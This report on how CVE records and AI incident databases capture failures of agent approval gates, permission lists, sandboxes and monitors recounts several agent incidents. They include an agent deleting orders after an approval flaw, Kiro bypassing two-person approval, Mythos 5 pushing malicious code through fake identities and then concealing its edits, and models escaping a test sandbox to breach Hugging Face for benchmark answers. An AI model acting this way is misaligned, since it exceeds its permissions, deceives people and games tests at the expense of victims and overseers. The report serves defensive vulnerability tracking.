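| Description | On 12 May 2026, an online retailer used an AI agent built with PraisonAI to free space on a server. After an employee approved one harmless command, a flaw in the approval gate (CVE-2026-56074) reportedly let the agent run others without asking. It deleted three days of customer orders. The retailer could not restore them and refunded 214 customers. |
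| Developer | PraisonAI |
| Deployer | The retailer; online retailers |
| Harmed parties | Online shoppers; the retailer |
| Implicated systems | PraisonAI; AI agent systems |
| Editor's note (optional) | The retailer published its account on 2 July 2026. |

The incident date is the day of the deletion, because editors prefer the event date to the publication date. "Reportedly" is appropriate because the only source is the retailer, which has an interest in blaming the software. The entry should name the company behind the language model only if the retailer's account names it.

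The AIID has no separate fields for the failed gate and the CVE number. A submitter can include both in the description, but could also complete every field without them. The AIID also lacks fields for other facts, some of which the Agent Incident Registry can record.

| Fact | AIID | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact releases of PraisonAI and the model | No field | No field described |
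| Which control failed | Description only | Guardrail field |
| Whether the agent got past it | Description only | Bypass field |
| CVE identifier | Description only | Optional link |
| Weakness class (CWE-863) | No field | No field described |
| The wording of the approval prompt | No field | No field described |
| The agent's permissions | No field | A field for tool access, "unknown" in all 487 records |
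| Whether anyone could undo the deletion | Description only | A field for reversibility, too rarely filled for analysis |

The registry would probably code this event as a failure that involved a semi-autonomous agent, caused real harm and had no attacker. It would also keep the retailer's loss separate from any record of the vulnerability, because the loss has its own source and victims.

If a backup had restored the orders within minutes, this would have been a harder case for the AIID, because its editors would have had to decide whether the interruption was more than an inconvenience.

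The retailer can preserve most of the missing facts by including them in its own account, because AIID editors store the full text of each source with the incident. The account should give the framework and model versions, quote the approval prompt, list the relevant commands in redacted form, and name the CVE. It should also specify whether the gate failed to prompt for approval or the employee approved the deletion by mistake, since the short description might not make that clear.

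## Searching the records, and what the searches miss

No single search finds every published failure of approval gates. The people who write CVE records use different product names, weakness classes and words for the same kind of flaw, and some GitHub advisories have no CVE at all. Incident databases need a separate search, because their entries often leave out which control failed.

### How to run the search

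These steps use approval gates as the example, but they work for any control:

1. Search by product, including former names and package names.
2. Read the project's own security advisories on GitHub, including any without a CVE.
3. Search by weakness class. CWE-356, CWE-862, CWE-863 and CWE-1427 are the obvious ones for approval gates, and CWE-451, CWE-693 and CWE-807 are worth adding.
4. Search by wording, with as many synonyms as possible.
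5. Follow the links in each record to the patch and to related advisories.
6. Merge entries that share an identifier, and note the index, the query and the date.

Agent products can change names quickly, so a search for only the current name could miss early reports. OpenClaw came out as Clawdbot in November 2025 and had become Moltbot and then OpenClaw by the end of January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

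The wording varies just as much. Amazon's record for Strands Agents Tools uses "human consent gate", the record of Google's flaw uses "confirmation", PraisonAI's advisories use "approval", and MITRE has adopted "human-in-the-loop". For permission lists, useful search terms also include "allowlist", "denylist" and "policy bypass".

Searching for synonyms does not help when a record contains almost no information. Microsoft's one-sentence description of CVE-2026-70331, a flaw in its Edge browser for iOS, does not mention any control. It only repeats the name of the weakness class and adds that an attacker could perform "spoofing".

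### What the four classes return

The table shows how many records each class has and how many of ten known approval failures are among them. The ten come from six products: PraisonAI (four), Strands Agents Tools (two), Google's ADK, MoviePilot, OpenClaw and the code editor Zed.

| Class | Records | Date of count | Known failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-356 | 48 | July 2026 | 1 (Zed) |
| CWE-862 | 19,855 | 9 November 2026 | 1 (PraisonAI, also under CWE-863) |
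| CWE-863 | 7,653 | Late September 2026 or after | 5 (four in PraisonAI, one in ADK) |
| CWE-1427 | 19 | 15 October 2026 | 3 (two in Strands Agents Tools, one in MoviePilot) |
| All four | | | 9 of 10 |

The search finds nine of the ten cases and misses OpenClaw's empty list of approvers, which is classed as CWE-183. Four of the ten cases came from lists of records under the same four classes that the search uses, so the search probably misses more than one in ten approval failures overall.

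CWE-356 should be the best class for this search but is one of the worst. The 48 records are from GCVE's July copy of MITRE's entry, and all predate MITRE's October rewrite of it. The last eight on the list are five flaws in PDF programs, one in a mind-mapping program and two in browsers, and none involves an agent. The exception in the table is CVE-2026-25805, in which Zed asked for permission to use a tool without showing what the tool would be told to do. Under the new definitions, a CNA might well put that flaw in CWE-451 instead.

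Counts for the same class also depend on the index. GCVE lists GitHub advisories beside CVE records, so one flaw can appear twice. The Yack index had 32 CVEs for the same MITRE class in July, while another index, Vuln Today, lists seven under MITRE's old name for the class.

The two authorization classes, by contrast, contain too many records to read in full. At one minute per record, GCVE's *CWE-863* would take more than three working weeks, and GCVE's *CWE-862* would take another eight. Most of the records concern ordinary software, such as WordPress plugins with a missing permission check. These classes are useful only when a search combines them with a product name or a phrase such as "tool approval".

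CWE-1427 has few enough records to read in full, although the count rose from 19 in mid-October to 29 a month later. Two of the ten records that GCVE displays concern a consent step. A third, CVE-2026-44246, is a permission failure that a search for "approval" or "consent" would miss. It concerns nnU-Net, an image-analysis program whose developers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. They had configured the list of outsiders who could trigger the agent to include whoever had opened the report.

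### Why GitHub advisories need their own search

A project can publish a GitHub advisory without requesting a CVE. Even when a CVE follows, it may come much later, as it did for the flaw in PraisonAI's approval cache.

CIRCL's *CWE-863* reproduces another example, a GitHub advisory from 18 June 2026 on PraisonAI's JavaScript package. Developers could supply a function to approve or refuse each tool call, but the package ran the tool before calling the function. If the function refused, the package still reported the call as rejected, so anyone who relied on that result would have concluded that the approval check worked. The flaw affects versions 1.4.0 to 1.7.1.

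This flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-57137, but more than a month later GitHub's entry still listed no NVD publication date. Someone who searched only NVD that July could have missed it.

Advisories also mention flaws that a class search would miss. The finder of this flaw listed related PraisonAI reports to show that this one was new. One of them, GHSA-63v4-w882-g4x2, describes cross-site scripting on a web page where people approve tool calls. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. It has its own class, CWE-79, so a search of the four classes would probably miss this report, even though it is relevant to approval gates. The finder also mentioned three flaws in the JavaScript package, including a sandbox escape, without giving identifiers.

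### What NVD no longer adds

Searching by product works best when the record includes a standard product name. NVD no longer tries to add one to every CVE. NIST now gives priority to certain groups, including flaws in critical software and flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. NVD still lists the other CVEs but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment".

NVD has had a backlog since early 2024. As part of the change, NIST also moved every backlogged CVE from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it may return to them as resources allow. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

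A small agent framework will probably fall outside NVD's priorities until someone exploits a flaw in it. The flaw's NVD page will then contain only what the CNA and other contributors supplied, which may not be enough for a product search. Of the ten CWE-1427 records that GCVE displays, only three, from Amazon, GitLab and Microsoft, include a product name in CPE, the standard format NVD uses. The other seven include records for MoviePilot and for two flaws in Eclipse Theia, a development environment. A security tool that matches a company's software against CPE names will not flag those seven unless someone adds the missing names.

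NIST also no longer reanalyses every record that changes after enrichment, only those where it knows the change materially affects its own data. A wrong version number, like the one in VulnCheck's advisory on PraisonAI, may therefore go unnoticed in NVD.

For agent frameworks, it is safer to search OSV or GitHub by package name first and use NVD as a second source. A company that depends on a framework can also ask NIST by email to enrich the relevant CVE.

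### How many CVEs concern AI?

Estimates of the number of AI-related CVEs differ widely. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. To sort them, Maugeri built a system of several AI agents in which one part proposes a label and another criticizes it.

| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
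| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The supply chain here means the software people use to build AI products. Maugeri concludes that the CVE list captures adversarial threats poorly, though reporting of them has increased since 2024. Some kinds of attack in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning are underrepresented. He recommends that future studies use the full text of advisories as well as the short CVE descriptions, which is also good advice for anyone searching by hand.

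The abstract gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, and even a small error rate matters when the target is so rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the other 126,000 records as AI-related, it would add about 1,260 false cases, more than half of the total it reported. The split between the two categories could also be wrong.

A searcher also cannot use the study to count failed safety controls, because it has no category for them. A faulty approval gate could count as a traditional flaw in AI software, or as an adversarial one if the attack begins with planted text.

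Black Kite's *The AI Factor* quotes the security company Trend Micro, which counted over 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's records. Maugeri found fewer in nearly five years. The rise in reporting may explain part of the gap, but Trend Micro almost certainly counted more kinds of product as AI. Neither figure measures how often AI products fail.

### One framework, 470 advisories

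Suwansathit and colleagues avoided the problem of defining AI by studying a single agent framework, OpenClaw. They collected 470 security advisories on it from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the software that contained the flaw. The table compares their full set with an earlier snapshot.

| Layer | February 2026 | April 2026 | Main safety controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | Login checks and access to approval settings |
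| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | Lists of permitted senders |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | Permission list and approvals for commands |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | Limits on files and network addresses |
| Sandbox container | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | Sandbox |
| Five other layers | 12 (6.3%) | 45 (9.6%) | |
| Total | 190 | 470 | |

The command policy and the sandbox together account for 116 advisories, or about 25%. This is the best available figure for the share that concerns approval, permission and sandbox controls, but it is probably too low because other layers also contain such controls. In the gateway, for example, an attacker with a stolen access token could rewrite the rules for which commands needed approval. In the messaging channels, 13 of the 35 advisories in the February count came from permission lists that identified people by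 names they could change. Someone who adopted a trusted person's display name could give the agent instructions.

The study also divides an attack into six stages and links each layer to them. The command policy and the sandbox belong to the last two stages, in which the attacker gains extra rights and does the damage. This fits their purpose, which is to limit an agent that an attacker has already influenced.

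Reading the advisories together shows a pattern that a reader of only one would miss. Suwansathit and colleagues trace three bypasses of the command permission list to the same design, though OpenClaw's developers fixed them separately. The policy checked a command's text, but the computer's shell could interpret that text differently. The sandbox had a similar design fault, because OpenClaw passed settings to Docker, the software that runs the container, without checking whether they weakened the isolation. The developers added 691 lines of code to fix it.

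These numbers are poor evidence of how common such flaws are in agents generally. OpenClaw attracted unusual attention from researchers because it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. Each component's share of the advisories also changes with that attention. Between the two snapshots, the combined share for the command policy and the sandbox fell from 33% to 25% while the number of advisories about them rose from 63 to 116, and neither change shows whether the controls became safer.

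Only 11 advisories (2.3%) concern the text the model reads, where prompt injection occurs. Prompt injection may be more common than this count indicates, because when an agent follows planted text and uses a tool it is allowed to use, people may have no reason to file an advisory.

### Searching the incident databases

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the best test so far of how well searching incident databases works. On 17 June 2026 they collected all 3,754 records from the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database (AIID). They searched for agents by the names of 98 agent products, by the databases' "agentic" tag, and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and checking 950 candidates against their sources, they kept 695 incidents.

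They then checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not returned, and 23 of those (8.2%) were relevant. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 relevant records in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 150 to 330. It therefore found about three-quarters of the relevant records using a prepared list of product names, and searching a single database for "AI agent" will find a much smaller share.

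Searching only one database also misses incidents. Among 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AIID entries with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, six of which are mainly about oversight. The last column counts cases in which the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. One incident can have several modes, so adding up the rows could count it more than once.

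| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 152 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
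| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed | 42 | 17 |
| Limited visibility | Users could not tell what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |

None of the 12 modes corresponds to a failed approval gate, so a searcher has to look in several. In one case of overextended authority, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access, bypassed the rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In a case with no timely intervention, a financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records because no approval step was in place.

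The databases are little help with this sorting because, according to Wang and colleagues, neither one records the agent's level of autonomy, whether there was a checkpoint, or how many actions the agent took after the last human input. The only way to find failed approval gates is to read the linked news reports, and those may not mention the gate either.

The coding seems fairly reliable. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they used a broad definition of an agent that includes Amazon's Alexa, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the 695 incidents (65%), a person was involved in every action the system took. The other 242 are a better starting point for readers interested in agents that act through tools.

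As Wang and colleagues stress, the counts cover reported incidents, so they cannot show how common each failure is. Public databases over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally. Comparing low and high autonomy is also difficult because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and most of the highly autonomous systems are recent. Of the 60 cases with no timely intervention, 54 involved high autonomy. A plausible explanation is that an agent can finish a harmful action before anyone reacts. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often people used these systems without trouble, which neither database records.

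## CVE, incident report, both or neither

Someone who searches the CVE list and the incident databases can find the same failure twice without realizing it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no field for a CVE identifier, and CVE records have no field for an incident. The four possible remedies are to give every broken control a CVE, leave such failures to incident reports, keep both records and link them, or create a new identifier for AI flaws.

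Linking the two records is best when a failure qualifies for both a CVE and an incident report, but most failures qualify for only one. Two questions are usually enough to decide where to record a failure.

### A CVE for every broken control

The best argument for more CVEs is that security teams already organize their work around them. Keller warns that without a shared registry, findings about AI products are scattered across blogs, code repositories and separate advisories. Suppliers use different labels for the same issue, and scanners cannot look for a flaw that nobody has listed. A company could keep running an agent with a known fault because none of its tools reports it.

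Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that companies will adopt a standard for AI flaws fastest if it is part of infrastructure they already use. It calls for the CVE Program to cover harmful artifacts, such as models with hidden triggers and poisoned datasets. The current rules already partly allow this, since CNAs may count products that someone has modified to be malicious as vulnerabilities.

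Palo Alto Networks also argues that AI breaks the traditional approach because it is probabilistic. That is true of a model but not of the approval gate around it. For example, PraisonAI's approval cache let through every later command once a user had approved one. A flaw in a control like this can get a CVE under the existing rules.

The word "every" makes the position too broad, because it would include a monitor that missed one theft and a model that once ignored an instruction to stop. No new release would fully fix either failure, so a scanner could flag the product indefinitely and security staff would learn to ignore the warning. Keller accepts that some AI issues will never get a supplier's patch and need other defences, such as tighter limits on what an agent's tools may do.

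The benefit is also smaller than it looks, because many new CVE records lack the standard product name that scanners use, and NVD no longer adds one to every record.

### Incident reports alone

Many agent failures have no faulty software version to patch. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. If so, the fault was in the test setup, and a CVE record would have no faulty release to list.

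Incident reports can also cover causes that a CVE leaves out, such as an account with too much access.

However, incident reports usually come after the damage. PraisonAI's approval flaw exposed everyone who ran an affected version, even if no one had yet lost data. If the project had waited for a victim before publishing, those users would not have known to upgrade. Incident reports alone are therefore reasonable for failures without a patch, but a poor choice for flaws in software that people install.

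### Both records, linked

Users can consult a CVE record to find out what to install, and an incident entry to find out what happened to someone who was exposed. Researchers currently have to read the sources for each case to find out how many published approval flaws have led to harm. They could avoid this if CVE records and incident entries were reliably linked.

CISA already publishes part of this information in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list. For example, it added CVE-2026-82329, a flaw in the software repository Artifactory, on 2 September 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Defenders can use the list to see which flaws attackers have used, but it is not meant to document what happened to each victim or whether an AI agent was involved.

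Linking a CVE to an incident report is difficult mainly because it requires evidence that a particular flaw contributed to a particular event, and often only the affected companies have the logs. Different people also write the two records at different times.

Few CVEs would need a link to an incident report at first, so the workload should be manageable. Of the 199 disclosed vulnerabilities in the Agent Incident Registry, only two involved real harm. The true share may be higher, since victims often do not report harm.

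### A new identifier for AI flaws

Some flaws fit neither system well. Suppose a researcher shows that a model reliably obeys instructions planted in calendar invitations, but nobody has been harmed and no single application is at fault. A CNA might refuse to assign a CVE, and the AIID would accept the finding only as an "issue". A separate identifier would at least give people a common name for the flaw.

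The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, already runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). Keller describes its work as building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development. AVID's entries do not consistently give the product version, which makes them less useful to someone who needs to know whether their own installation is safe.

The proposed AI Vulnerability Enumeration would struggle to gain adoption, because an identifier is useful only if suppliers, scanners and databases all use it. PraisonAI's approval flaw already has three identifiers, and a fourth would add to the duplication. A new scheme would be more useful if it assigned identifiers only to flaws that the CVE rules exclude.

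The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a plan for a CNA that focuses on agents. It would assign ordinary CVEs under the same rules as every other CNA, so it could not number a failed internal monitor, for instance. But it could help small agent frameworks that have no CNA of their own, and staff who handled agent flaws every day might choose weakness classes more consistently. For approval gates, permission lists and sandboxes, this is probably the most useful of the proposals.

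The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Such centres let organizations exchange information about threats, often in confidence. Palo Alto Networks supports the idea, and in January 2026 it described the centre as still to be established. The plan also encourages organizations to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing systems, so it does not call for a new numbering scheme.

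An AI-ISAC could be most useful for failures that never reach a public record. An AI laboratory that found a serious gap in its monitor could warn others that use similar monitors. But the public would not learn about the gap, so an AI-ISAC could not replace CVEs or incident reports.

Keller advises companies to keep an internal register, for now, of AI weaknesses that lack CVEs. He suggests sorting them by the categories in OWASP's list of risks and in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This takes little effort, and companies can add a public identifier later if one becomes available.

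### Two questions that decide where to file

Someone with a broken control should ask:

1. Is there a fixable flaw in a product that is or has been public?
2. Did an event cause harm, or nearly cause it?

| Fixable flaw in a public product? | Harm or near harm? | What to file | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | CVE | Consent flaw in Strands Agents Tools |
| No | Yes | Incident report | UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026 |
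| Yes | Yes | Both, linked | Breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| No | No | Usually neither | Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents |

"Fixable" excludes a monitor's ordinary misses but includes a coding error in the monitor. "Public" excludes a company's private tools. "Nearly" follows the AIID's test, so it applies only if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm.

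A CNA or an editor makes the final decision, so anyone unsure should still submit the report. The answers can also change. A flaw with no known victim may later have one, and an investigation may trace an incident to a flaw that nobody had noticed.

### CVE only: the consent flaw in Strands Agents Tools

CVE-2026-78379 records a flaw in Strands Agents Tools that let a tool call switch off human consent. Users can fix it by upgrading, and CISA knew of no attacks when Amazon published the record, so the CVE is enough for now without an incident report.

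If a company later discovers that someone used planted text to exploit this flaw and run code on its server, it should submit an incident report that includes the CVE number. The CVE record should then link to the incident, though its description and score could stay the same.

### Incident only: Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

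Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations across 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. For Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

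No product had a flaw that a supplier could patch. AISI stresses that the agents did not escape their sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.

AISI made its repairs to its own set-up. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other organizations can copy these measures, but there is no update for them to install.

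One could argue that the flaw was in Mythos 5 itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this possibility for AISI by repeating the test in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

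These problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A CVE for Mythos 5 could give the false impression that only one product was affected. An incident report can describe the behaviour without implying a particular defect to repair.

Whether anyone was harmed depends partly on what counts as harm. Anthropic writes in its assessment that the actions "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI (2026) concludes that they caused no real-world harm. The maintainer at least had to deal with a deceptive submission. In any case, the event meets the AIID's test for near harm, because the agent put a real project at risk and an outsider stopped it. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance.

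An incident entry should record which controls AISI had deliberately left off. Otherwise, someone might count the event as a failure of filters that were not running.

### Neither: gaps in a laboratory's own monitoring

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). The monitoring system was not a public product, so the CVE rules advise against assigning an identifier. The findings came from an authorized test, so there was no harmful event to report as an incident.

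The AIID could still list METR's report as an issue, which would make the report easier to find, but only because METR published it. Most failures of this kind probably never become public, even though a laboratory's internal monitor may be one of the main safeguards on its strongest models.

### Both: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws. The models ran with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse reduced or switched off, as in AISI's test. They had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through a proxy inside OpenAI's network, which OpenAI (2026) later identified as Artifactory, a JFrog product.

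The models found and used a zero-day in Artifactory, a flaw unknown to the supplier. They then gained further access within OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine connected to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and they broke into its production database to get them.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

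The answer to both questions is yes, because Artifactory is a public product that JFrog fixed for all its customers, and Hugging Face suffered a real breach. OpenAI's test relied on Artifactory as part of the sandbox's network boundary, although JFrog does not sell it as a safety control for agents.

#### Which CVE was it?

Several CVE records for Artifactory appeared on 27 July. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes. The news article *Before the Hugging Face Breach* names three of them and reports that neither company had confirmed whether these were the flaws used in the test.

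OpenAI attributes the escape to one zero-day in the proxy, while JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) refers to several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said on 28 July that its models had found other Artifactory flaws during the review that followed, which explains at least part of the difference.

An advisory from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL, 2026) lists at least ten CVEs and reports that an OpenAI model had exploited the vulnerabilities the advisory describes. OpenAI's post supports this for only one Artifactory flaw and does not give its CVE number. The accounts published that July therefore establish that an Artifactory flaw contributed to the breach, but not which one.

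#### Do the records cite each other?

The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the breach as incident 1604, with 12 linked reports. The summary on its *ExploitGym* page mentions a vulnerability in a "package-registry proxy" but doesn't name Artifactory. The list of implicated systems includes GPT-5.6 Sol and ExploitGym, but not Artifactory. No CVE number appears in the summary, the list or the editor's notes.

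Timing explains much of this. Editors created the entry on 22 July, according to the AI Incident Database, five days before the CVE records appeared and six days before OpenAI named the product.

NCSC-NL's advisory links to JFrog's documentation and OpenAI's post, but not to incident 1604. OpenAI's post is also one of the 12 reports in the incident entry, so a patient researcher could use it to connect the two records. A search for sandbox failures would probably miss the CVEs, because their descriptions concern access tokens, web addresses and file handling in a software repository.

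### A linked pair of records

The draft below links incident 1604 to CVE-2026-65618, one of the CVEs credited to OpenAI's researchers. This CVE is only a candidate match, and the draft records that uncertainty. Rows marked "New" need a field that at least one of the two systems lacks.

| Field | CVE record | Incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-65618 | AIID incident 1604 |
| Product | JFrog Artifactory | Existing list of systems, with Artifactory added |
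| Cause | Improper checking of web addresses (CWE-918) | See the linked CVE |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5 (medium) | Breach of a production database; credentials replaced |
| Affected and fixed versions | As listed in JFrog's advisory | See the linked CVE |
| Date | Published 27 July 2026 | 11 July 2026, inferred by the editors |
| People and organizations | Found by OpenAI researchers | Developer and deployer: OpenAI. Harmed: Hugging Face and OpenAI |
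| New: version in use | Not applicable | Not disclosed |
| New: control that failed | Not applicable | Network boundary of the test sandbox |
| New: controls off by design | Not applicable | Filters against high-risk cyber activity |
| New: linked record | AIID incident 1604 | CVE-2026-65618 |
| New: strength of link | Possible: same product, but use of this flaw unconfirmed | Possible: same product, but use of this flaw unconfirmed |
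| New: evidence for link | OpenAI's post and the credit in the CVE record | OpenAI's post and the credit in the CVE record |

The failed control belongs in the incident record because it depends on how OpenAI used the product. If another company used Artifactory only to store its own software, the same flaw would have nothing to do with an agent's sandbox.

The link could be marked "confirmed", "possible" or "ruled out". Keeping ruled-out links would stop the next person from repeating the same guess. If OpenAI confirmed that its models had used a different flaw, the editors could mark this link "ruled out" and add the correct one.

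Naming the exact flaw also matters to users. The fixes credited to OpenAI came in July, in Artifactory 7.161.15. CVE-2026-82329, the Artifactory flaw that CISA listed in September, affects releases in the 7.161 series before 7.161.20, so a company that had installed the July update would still have been exposed to it. An incident entry that mentioned only "an Artifactory vulnerability" would not help the company tell this flaw from those fixed in July.

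A CVE record and an AIID entry can have a basic link without new fields. A CNA can add the incident entry's web address to the CVE record's references, and an AIID editor can put the CVE number in the entry's notes. Software could not tell what such a link meant, so anyone counting linked cases would have to read them. Whoever publishes the second record should also notify whoever maintains the first, who may otherwise have no particular reason to look at it again.

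### What a second record costs

#### Double counting

A count of AI failures that added AIID incidents to CVEs could include the Hugging Face breach nine times, as one incident and eight vulnerabilities. Yet OpenAI attributes the escape to a single Artifactory flaw. AISI's test could likewise count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions.

Researchers can avoid double counting by keeping separate totals for vulnerabilities and incidents and by stating what they count as one event. Links between records of the same failure make double counting easier to detect, because without them the records appear to describe separate failures.

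#### Duplicated work

CNAs already struggle with the number of reports they receive, and a second record adds work for someone. Copying facts between records also introduces errors, as NCSC-NL's broad statement about the exploited flaws shows.

Dates are easy to confuse as well. JFrog reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". But OpenAI still described the patch as under way on 21 July, ten days after the breach date that AIID editors inferred. The two companies may have been counting from different events. An incident entry that repeated JFrog's figure without its starting point would mislead readers about how long the flaw stayed open.

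Each record should keep the facts its maintainers can check and link to the other record for the rest. The CNA would then maintain the version numbers, and the incident editors would maintain the account of the harm.

#### Details that help attackers

An incident report can reveal a flaw before a fix exists. OpenAI handled this fairly well. Its post of 21 July described the faulty software by its function without naming it. JFrog announced the fix on 27 July, and OpenAI named Artifactory the next day. Hugging Face had already advised its users to replace their access tokens. Withholding the name gave only limited protection, because a skilled attacker could have guessed the product from a short list of package proxies.

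Linking a CVE to a successful breach carries some risk even after a fix is released, because attackers learn that old installations are worth trying. JFrog notes that customers who run Artifactory on their own machines need more time and coordination to update it. CISA's list of exploited flaws carries the same risk, which is usually worth taking because the warning also prompts companies to patch.

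Public instructions can also reach other agents. In AISI's test, one agent left messages on GitHub about accounts and files that others could reuse, and later agents found and used them. Incident entries should therefore leave out the attack method. Defenders can act without it if they know the product, the fixed version and the control that failed.
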